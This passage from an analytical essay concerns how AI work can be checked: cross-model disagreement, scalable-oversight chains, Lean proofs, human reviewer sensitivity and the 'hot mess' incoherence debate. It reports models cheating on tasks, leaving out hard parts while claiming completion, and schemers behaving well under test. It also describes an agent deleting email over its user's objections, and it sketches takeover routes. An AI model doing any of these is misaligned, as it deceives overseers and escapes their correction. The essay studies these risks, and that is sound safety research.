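If models tend to accept their own mistakes, a company could use a different model as the checker. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way of doing this. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer. The second model doesn't write a review. The researchers only measure how surprised it is, using the probability p that it assigns to each token of the answer:

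surprise = exp(−average of log p)

For a one-token answer, the surprise is 1 ÷ p, where p is the probability the second model gives that token. A probability of 80% gives a surprise of 1.25, and 2% gives 50. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns a low probability to 1942.

The researchers measured how well surprise identifies wrong answers using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73. The first model's own uncertainty did worse, averaging 0.59, because a model can be confidently wrong.

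The checker did not have to be the stronger model. On MMLU, the method's effectiveness had no clear relation to the gap in ability between the two models, and the authors conclude that other differences between them mattered more. This is important because no stronger model exists to check the strongest one.

Results were weaker on other tests, with modest gains on school mathematics problems. On some questions that required retrieving facts, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal, and a stronger checker did help. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and the tasks had short answers. An AUROC of 0.73 is too low for approving work, but it is more useful for deciding which answers a person should look at first.

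Two models catch more errors than one only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 30% do. Pfau's worry about correlated errors applies here because companies train their models on much of the same text and often with similar methods. Models that differ clearly on a general-knowledge test may differ less on questions about superintelligence, where they have learned from the same few writers.

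### Overseeing a stronger system

In one version of scalable oversight, a model that people trust helps them check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it helps check the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain would work. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent on that scale is expected to score about 91% of the available points.

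They then calculated the chance that the chain would successfully oversee a system 400 points stronger than the first trusted model. It was 51.7% for a debate in front of a judge, 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary sloppy errors, because the stronger side in the games is trying to defeat its overseer and a sloppy model is not. Greenblatt's apparent-success-seeking is an intermediate case, since a model that has learned to make its work look finished can mislead a reviewer without any long-term aim. But the games are too easy in one respect, because the experimenters knew which side had won. In a fuzzy task, people may never learn whether the overseer was right. Leike's team worked on oversight of such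 tasks for much of 2025 and reported little progress.

### Formal proof

Demski replied to his colleague that he could still ask o3-pro for a machine-checkable proof, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. In Lean, a widely used system for such proofs, an author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in an exact language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether any person can follow it, so here, at least, a stronger model's errors are no harder to find than a weaker one's.

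OpenAI used this method on a large scale in October 2026, when it released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those by reading the arguments, as Demski did, and there are now hundreds of them from a model much stronger than o1.

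Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose somebody wants a guarantee that a program sorts a list of names correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The author should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

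Mathematical statements can go wrong in similar ways. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A familiar-looking formula can therefore mean something else in the formal language. A theorem can also assume conditions that contradict each other, such as a number being both even and odd. Any conclusion follows from such conditions, so the proof is valid but the theorem applies to nothing.

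Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, which may run to thousands of lines. But the statement often relies on definitions that someone also has to read, and a model that writes both the statement and the proof can succeed by making the statement easier to prove. A company that rewards such a model whenever the proof checker Lean accepts its work would be training it to write easier statements.

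Formal proof thus greatly extends what can be checked, but only where people can say exactly what they want. They can do this for much of mathematics and for some programs. In safety research, formal proof could confirm that a piece of code does what its specification says. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about questions like whether a test for honesty really measures honesty, and nobody has a formal statement of that to prove.

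### How good human checkers need to be

People remain the last check on work that has no exact test, so their ability to find errors matters. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a way to measure it with signal detection theory, a standard model from the psychology of perception. In this model, wrong work looks more suspicious to a reviewer on average, and the reviewer flags whatever passes some threshold of suspicion. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

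A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspiciousness of correct and wrong work, measured in standard deviations. A test with known errors reveals it:

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct work flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(95%) is 1.645. A reviewer who has to miss no more than a share e of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of a, needs a sensitivity of

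d′ = z(1 − a) + z(1 − e)

With false alarms at 5%, catching 80% of errors takes 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.5. Catching 95% takes about 3.3.

Untrained readers are far from this. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's step-by-step reasoning about a moral situation, along with an image, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Each person judged one example, and 15.5% of those shown sound reasoning reported an error. The last column applies the formula to the study's figures.

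| Kind of error | Readers who reported an error | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

With a sensitivity of 0.75, readers would have to flag more than half of the sound reasoning to catch 80% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined, and AI checkers were poor at spotting them too. This fits Greenblatt's experience of models leaving out the harder parts of a task and reporting it as done. Readers have to know what should have been there to notice an omission, because there is no text to object to.

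The odds that a reader would report an error also fell by about 39% when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", although readers did not trust the reasoning any more. These readers were paid online workers who took one quick look, and experts with time and a stake in the result should do much better. The workers' scores are a baseline for how well ordinary readers catch errors in fluent writing.

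### Why practice may fade

Good human checkers can be hard to keep once automatic checking works well. Gan and Gan assume that human skill and an automatic checker supply independent evidence, so the squares of their sensitivities (d′) add. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 catches half the errors alone, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding a checker with a d′ of 2.5 raises the combined d′ to √(2.71 + 6.25), or 2.99, and together they catch 91% at the same false-alarm rate.

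By the same arithmetic, the reviewer's training adds little once the checker is good. The next table uses the paper's formula to compare an untrained person, with a d′ of 0.5, to that trained reviewer.

| Automatic checker | Errors caught with an untrained person | Errors caught with a trained reviewer | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% | 37 points |
| Weak (d′ of 1.5) | 47% | 72% | 25 points |
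| Good (d′ of 2.5) | 82% | 91% | 9 points |
| Excellent (d′ of 4) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

An organisation that justifies spending on training by the errors that training prevents will spend less on it as its checker improves, even if the organisation is careful and plans ahead. In the paper's simulation, the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and plans for the checker to fail sometimes, but with the excellent checker it still stops setting aside routine work for practice. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with the weak checker catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

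The gap shrinks once the organisation starts retraining. After ten periods without a checker, the two organisations catch 71.5% and 77.8% of errors. But retraining can't protect decisions people make before it starts to help. If skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs.

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and the better checker still lowers the organisation's total expected cost. The model's main assumption could also be wrong. Some tools make expert judgment more valuable, for instance by pointing an expert to the passages that need thought, and a better tool of that kind would be a reason to train more.

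There is some evidence that unaided skill fades. Gan and Gan cite a study of clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the drop.

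Aviation regulators have worried about the same thing for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their operations, citing an increase in handling errors. In 2016 its auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Nuclear regulation is stricter. A US reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active and must pass an operating test every year.

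A laboratory could borrow such rules. Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum. To meet a target of 90% detection at 5% false alarms, the reviewers would need a d′ of 2.9 without the checker. A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who meets that target from one who catches only half the errors.

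An organisation can also have enough skilled people in one role and too few in another. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, the conference whose papers Alharbi used, rose by 59.8%. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%, so their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. The people who make the final judgment on AI safety research may become scarce in the same way, because a laboratory can add AI reviewers much faster than it can train people to settle those reviewers' disagreements.

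The framework mostly concerns a checker that visibly stops working. An automatic checker for safety research is more likely to keep giving confident verdicts on work it can no longer judge. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker on new cases drawn from current work, and planting errors where natural ones are too rare. These tests would reveal a decline in its ability to catch the kinds of error testers know how to plant.

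## Whether the failures that remain are random errors or pursuit of wrong goals

Testers can plant only the kinds of error they expect, so they need some idea of how more capable models will fail. People who expect careless errors to fade predict that the remaining failures will come from pursuing wrong goals. That follows only if improvement removes careless errors faster than it removes wrong goals. If both decline at the same rate, most failures will still be careless, however few remain.

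### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed in a blog post that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. Stories in which a superintelligence destroys humanity usually assume that it pursues one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He called this property supercoherence and doubted that intelligence produces it. People are the most intelligent animals, he argued, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He also wrote that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and that what they do depends on small details such as the wording of a prompt.

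To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, the entities ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. His raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He also suggested that people may judge a clever animal incoherent only because they don't understand its plans. Readers added that simple things are easy to describe as pursuing one goal, which makes a thermostat look more coherent than a person. These problems are serious enough that the survey is better treated as the origin of the idea than as evidence for it.

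He also saw that a less coherent agent could be more effective. An agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective.

He argued, as reassurance, that the faults of an incoherent AI would be obvious at every stage of development, while a supercoherent AI with subtly wrong aims might cooperate until its aims and people's diverged. An incoherent AI's faults are obvious in work with good tests, like the database program, but not in the Brazil memo.

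### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to a model about 30 times and compared the results. They split the model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, while one that reads sometimes too high and sometimes too low has variance. The team then added up both parts over all the questions:

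incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error varies from run to run. The team reasoned that a system pursuing a wrong goal would fail the same way each time, which would appear as bias, while a "hot mess" would fail in different ways, which would appear as variance.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which go up to 32 billion parameters. The team did the work in the summer of 2025, so all of them are far behind the best systems of late 2026. The main tasks were:

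- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and from MMLU
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected
- an artificial task in which very small models learned to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a curved surface

All of these tasks have a defined target, except some open-ended versions of the safety questions. The team needed one because it had to know the right answer to calculate how far a model's answer was from it.

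### A small case

Suppose a model answers one question, and an evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model errs at random with probability p. Its average score is 1 − p, which is p short of a perfect score, so its bias squared is p². The variance of the scores is p(1 − p). Together they add up to p, the error rate, so

incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ p = 1 − p

| Error rate p | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
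|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.0384 | 96% |

On a single right-or-wrong question, the incoherence measure gives no information beyond the error rate. A model whose error rate falls from 50% to 4% goes from 50% to 96% incoherent, even though it errs for the same reason as before, only less often.

The calculation also leaves out why the model errs. Mythos Preview cheated on impossible tasks 20% of the time. If it had the same 20% chance of cheating on each task, its misbehaviour would count as 80% incoherent, even though it always cheated for the same purpose, to make the task look done.

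Some of the paper's own measures work this way. For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic test 1 or 0 and split its error into bias and variance, so a test that fails at random with probability p contributes p² to the bias and p(1 − p) to the variance.

Multiple-choice questions give more information, because a model can be wrong in different ways. One of the paper's measures, the Brier score, treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and adds up the squared differences from the correct list. A model that errs 90% of the time and always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 10%. If it spread the same errors evenly over three wrong options, its incoherence would be 40%. The difference almost disappears when errors are rare. At a 4% error rate, the two figures are 96% and 97%.

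The main measure in the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = D(right answer, average answer) + average of D(average answer, each answer)

The first term replaces squared bias, and the second is the variance. The team computes the average answer by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. If a model replies with a single letter and is right in most runs, its average answer is almost entirely the right letter, so nearly all of its error counts as variance. The team asked the frontier models for a probability for every option, so that their answers could reflect uncertainty, and reports similar patterns with the different measures.

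### Length, difficulty and size

Incoherence rose with the length of the work. The team sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and software tasks by how many actions it took. Errors on the longer ones varied more from run to run, and this held for all the frontier models and tasks in the study. Models were also less accurate on questions that made them reason longer, so length partly reflects difficulty. To separate the two, the team split runs on the same question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent.

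The arithmetic of the small case can't produce this result by itself. Errors are common on difficult questions, so the arithmetic would make incoherence look lower on them, but the team found that it was higher.

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the team calls the second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than size did.

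An invented example suggests an explanation. Two models answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions many times. Both always miss the same ten easy questions, because they lack a fact or because the answer key is wrong. On the other 90 easy questions, the smaller model errs at random 5% of the time and the larger one 1%. On each hard question, those rates are 60% and 40%.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
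|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: wrong answers per 100 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| Easy questions: incoherence | 29% | 8% |
| Hard questions: wrong answers per 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Hard questions: incoherence | 40% | 60% |

Neither model has a goal, yet incoherence falls on the easy questions and rises on the hard ones, as it did for Qwen3. It falls on the easy questions because improvement removed the slips and left the gaps in knowledge, and it rises on the hard ones because improvement turned frequent failure into occasional failure.

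In the artificial task, the team trained models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate, step by step, a program that moves toward the lowest point of a surface. The larger models came much closer to the right point on average, but their individual paths still scattered, so bias fell faster than variance. The team concludes that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

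### What random errors mean for checking

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias almost unchanged. The team collected 320 answers to every GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo the first one.

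Where people can rerun a model, though, random errors are easier to catch than errors it makes every time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a particular wrong answer on each independent run, and otherwise answers correctly. In five runs, the answers will disagree 67% of the time, which is a warning, and a majority vote will be wrong only 6% of the time. If the model makes the same error on every run, the answers will all agree and the majority vote will still be wrong.

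A company that reruns its models therefore removes mostly variance, and the remaining errors will mostly be consistent ones, like those the models repeated on a second attempt in Jin and colleagues' medical-image study.

For work like the Brazil memo, rerunning the model helps less. If two memos give opposite advice, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, and two memos that agree may share a mistake.

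### The dispute over what "incoherent" means

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues wrote that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The user RobertM soon responded to the post on LessWrong with *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026).

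He mainly objected that the paper defines incoherence in one way but draws conclusions as if the word had its ordinary meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it rarely makes mistakes. A superintelligence that dominated humanity could fit that description. A broken model that always gives the same answer, however, counts as perfectly coherent.

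One author conceded in the comments that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". The author also distinguished this property from two others that the team had not studied: how many errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are consistent with one another. Consistency within a run matters a great deal for safety, because an agent that settles on a harmful aim at the start and pursues it through a thousand steps can do damage even if another run would have settled on something else.

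Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written far more hastily than the paper, and revised it, but he defended the paper itself. He thought RobertM's imagined model would be much better to have, because its wrong goals would differ between copies and change over time. He also rejected the suggestion that the paper ignores hidden schemers, because a schemer consistently achieves an outcome that people don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

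Sohl-Dickstein is right about how the framework classifies scheming, but an evaluator using it could miss a schemer if the measurements leave out the situation in which the schemer acts. A schemer that behaves well in every test, and harms people only when it sees a real opportunity, would show only ordinary slips in the tests. RobertM made this point when he wrote that schemers can look incoherent but friendly during measurement.

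RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about whether larger models are more incoherent. RobertM thought the results leaned against this, since Gemma 3 became less incoherent on four of five groups of questions as its size increased. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings the paper presents side by side show a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. But one of those two is the 2023 opinion survey, and the other is the artificial task with very small models. The results for actual language models are mixed, which fits Sohl-Dickstein's more careful conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

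Another critic questioned what the result on length shows, which Sohl-Dickstein considers the most robust result. The critic argued that for many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering, and comparing long and short runs on the same question wouldn't show anything about how models fail. The critic accepted that length and incoherence go together but thought the experiments didn't establish why.

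The objection weakens claims about the cause more than the forecast. If the correlation also holds for tasks that take days, we can use it to predict whether errors on long tasks will vary from run to run. But the team measured tasks that 2025 models could finish in an hour or less, so extending the trend to multi-day tasks is a guess.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect random errors rather than pursuit of wrong goals. A language model produces one step after another, and very few systems that do this steer toward a fixed objective, so developers have to train a model to do it. RobertM replied that very few such systems produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably yields models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work for every property they want. The exchange doesn't settle whether training will give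 models the ability to pursue a goal before it gives them the right goal.

One commenter argued that failures that vary a lot are some evidence, though extremely weak, that models acquire good aims at least as fast as they acquire abilities. The commenter reasoned that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong objective would usually know the best way to achieve it and do that every time, so its failures should be consistent. An AI whose objective changed from run to run might also lose track of it from one day to the next, and so achieve little.

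Another reader objected that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose, and an evaluator comparing several games would mistake this for random error.

### Why a constant error is not a goal

The paper's two categories do not match the distinction between sloppy errors and goal-directed failures. As RobertM pointed out, the small models in the artificial task ended up far from the right point because they could not follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for a different point. Similarly, a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it in every run. Both failures count as bias, but they come from a lack of skill or knowledge.

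Repeated failure alone is not enough evidence that an AI is pursuing a goal. It is more suspicious when different errors on different tasks all lead toward the same outcome, or when the behaviour adapts to obstacles. An AI that gets a date wrong will usually accept a correction, but an AI with the goal of avoiding a test will look for another way when the first is blocked. Measuring this requires changing the situation, and the 30 runs in the paper all repeat the same one.

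Hägele and colleagues come closer to the problem of slop in a short passage that splits bias itself:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of the training objective from what developers intended

They believe the second part of the bias was negligible in their experiments, because a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a program has tests. They expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly. As models became more capable, the variance and the first part of the bias would shrink toward zero, but the models would pursue the flawed objective more faithfully. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important, along with research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job.

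Training a model on reviewers' approval of strategy memos fits that description closely. As the model improves, it should stop making random blunders, but it should reliably choose a weak argument over a strong one when reviewers find the weak one more convincing. This failure is consistent, but there is no hidden plan behind it. Apparent-success-seeking, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to poor grading in training, is a failure of this kind.

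A model can stop making random errors and still do systematically bad work because training rewarded it. The failures that remain after random errors are gone therefore aren't necessarily goal-directed. Whether to call such work pursuit of a wrong goal is partly a matter of definition, but it needs a different remedy from secret plotting. Better grading might fix it, while monitoring for secret plots won't find it.

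### Whether a sloppy system would bungle a takeover

Some people find apparent-success-seeking reassuring for another reason. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked why the sloppiness that spoils safety research would not also spoil any complicated plan to take power. They compared such an AI to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who kept up a deception for years but failed because the product never worked. An AI that cared mostly about appearances would also struggle to equip an army, since buying equipment involves many decisions that are hard to check and many sellers who might cheat it.

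Greenblatt answered that how well a sloppy AI could plan a takeover depends on why its work is sloppy. If it lacks the skill, its takeover plans will be poor too. If it has the skill but is pursuing another goal, such as looking good, it could do excellent work on a plan that served its own aims. He places current models somewhere between these two cases.

He also thinks that slop and takeover belong to different stages. In his takeover scenario, AI systems are much more capable than people in nearly every way and could run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army by themselves. Such systems would not seem sloppy, and would do careless work only where it served them. Even then, people might find it very hard to get good conceptual safety research out of them, because anyone can see whether a robot army works but not whether a theory of alignment is right. Slop could therefore spoil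 the safety research first, and takeover could come later. He thinks slop and takeover may share a cause.

The commenter replied that this assumes a lot. Models are far better at some tasks than at others, and people should expect this to continue unless something changes. If developers did solve the problem for hard-to-check work, the new systems would be capable of a takeover but would no longer have the fault that Greenblatt fears.

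The reply is fair to the extent that Greenblatt assumes broad competence. But developers could make AI systems competent at hard-to-check work without giving them the goal of doing it well. A system might learn to judge strategy well because its strategies had real consequences in training, but still use that judgment to earn approval.

The Redwood Research post describes how this could end in a takeover, in an appendix written mostly by Greenblatt's colleague Alex Mallen:

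1. Training teaches an AI to care about apparent success, or about reward, or about something else that went along with success in training.
2. Training on customers' real work teaches it to look further ahead, for instance to whether anyone will ever discover a shortcut.
3. Once it is capable enough, seizing control becomes the most reliable way to get what it cares about, because people who have lost control can no longer mark its work down.

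The AI in this story has an aim similar to that of current models that leave tasks unfinished, but it pursues that aim over a longer period and with much greater ability. It never hides a long-standing plan against humanity. Greenblatt acknowledges many complications. For example, different AIs might have different goals and report each other, although he adds that they might also raise too many false alarms for people to sort through.

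The post also suggests a route from sloppy training to scheming. Companies reward models for doing well in training, which often means gaming it, and also prefer models that behave well with customers. A schemer does both, since gaming the training keeps its goals intact and behaving well elsewhere avoids suspicion. Other kinds of model would also meet both criteria, so this is a reason to worry about scheming but not a prediction that it will happen.

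Sohl-Dickstein's argument has some force against all these scenarios, because many copies of an AI would find it hard to cooperate on a takeover if their aims varied from run to run. But companies select strongly against such inconsistency, since customers also have little use for an agent that forgets its aim. One critic of the 2023 post therefore proposed replacing "intelligence" in the older arguments about AI risk with the product of intelligence and coherence, and thought the arguments would still hold.

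### Greenblatt's five regimes

Greenblatt sorts the possibilities into five deliberately exaggerated regimes. They differ in what the AIs do and in how much of it people notice.

| Regime | What the AIs do | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Poor work that looks good, wherever checking is hard | Plausible results, with faults that are possible to notice but hard to cure |
| Hackistan | Blatant and increasingly sophisticated cheating | Cheating that is often easy to find afterwards but hard to stop |
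| Schemeria | Scheming, or pursuit of other long-term misaligned goals | Repeated proof, such as attempts by AIs to run copies outside the company's control |
| Lurkville | Scheming, but lying in wait | Nothing unusual |
| Easyland | No scheming, and good habits from training that carry over to new tasks | Nothing unusual |

He says the regimes don't cover every case and can overlap, and he expects a blend. He thinks AI companies are biased against noticing Slopolis, though he is more optimistic than Wentworth that some of their employees will notice it.

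How soon a scheming AI acts on its hidden goals depends partly on whether it expects the next model to share them. An AI that expects the next model to have different goals may panic, act early and get caught, while one that expects its goals to carry over can wait.

Lurkville and Easyland look the same from the outside. Greenblatt thinks people could tell them apart only if they were confident that the AIs couldn't scheme undetected, for instance because the AIs were too disorganised or couldn't do enough hidden reasoning. The hot mess findings offer some reassurance, because an AI that can't keep to one aim for long would probably struggle to scheme undetected. But that reassurance lasts only while AIs stay disorganised, and companies are working to make them more organised.

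In both Slopolis and Hackistan, the AIs produce what training rewarded. This fits neither possibility the hot mess paper opens with, that AI will pursue unintended goals or that it will fail at random. Greenblatt thinks Slopolis could be mostly a problem of ability or mostly one of alignment, and that the AIs may not know their work is poor.

He guesses that Slopolis comes first because current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read and don't share a large memory that people can't inspect. If companies drop either feature before AI systems fully automate AI research, which he considers likely, he would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville. At much higher levels of capability, he would worry about them even if companies kept both features.

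### Clumsy systems and careless people

All five regimes leave open how capable an AI has to be before its wrong aims become catastrophic. The argument that slop fades assumes this threshold is so high that any AI reaching it no longer makes sloppy errors. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) argues that the threshold depends on the people defending against the AI. He thinks most published stories of AI takeover are about whether a brilliant AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation, and few are about what a moderately capable one could do to a civilisation that responds badly.

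He presents this as a third path to disaster, in addition to the two Wentworth describes, scheming and slop. He imagines AIs that are slightly better than people in the relevant fields, have plainly bad goals and make little effort to hide them. They work slowly with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus, partly in public. The people who notice can't stop them, because those with the power to do so are busy, unconvinced or involved.

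Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing incidents. The head of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email, and it deleted messages while she tried to stop it. Another agent inside Meta posted inaccurate advice without approval, and an employee who followed it caused a serious security incident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, said that the company's HR department rebuked him after he warned that its secrets were poorly protected against theft. From these incidents, Kendiukhov extrapolates to governments ordering a laboratory to switch off its safety measures, companies skipping an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2%, and people openly helping a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

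These incidents show that AI companies can be careless, but none did damage on anything like the scale Kendiukhov has in mind. Organisations often become more careful after a serious accident. One reader hoped for a near miss that would have that effect, and Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which humanity survives probably include one.

A second reader argued that clumsy systems are much less likely to kill everyone. AI development depends on things such as chip factories and laboratories, and widespread careless AI might break those first. The reader imagined an internet so clogged with scams, faulty code and worthless research papers that people gave up on it and mostly stopped making advanced chips. That would be a disaster, but some people would survive, and it would stop the development of stronger AI.

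How much a clumsy attempt matters also depends on what people do after it fails. Suppose an AI's plan needs 50 steps, the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. If people shut the system down after the first failure, the chance of success is about 8%. If they let similar systems make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. These figures are invented, and a real planner could repair some of its mistakes, but the example shows why a sloppy system that would probably fail at a takeover is still unsafe if people respond slowly.

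Another incident on Kendiukhov's list shows how a careless error can give a model a consistent wrong goal. Somebody at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a training run while reorganising code. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could in reply to every prompt. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

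This fault was obvious, but an AI that writes training code or designs the scoring for a model's honesty could make a similar mistake whose result looks normal. A sloppy error by one model would then lead the next model to competently pursue a goal that nobody chose.
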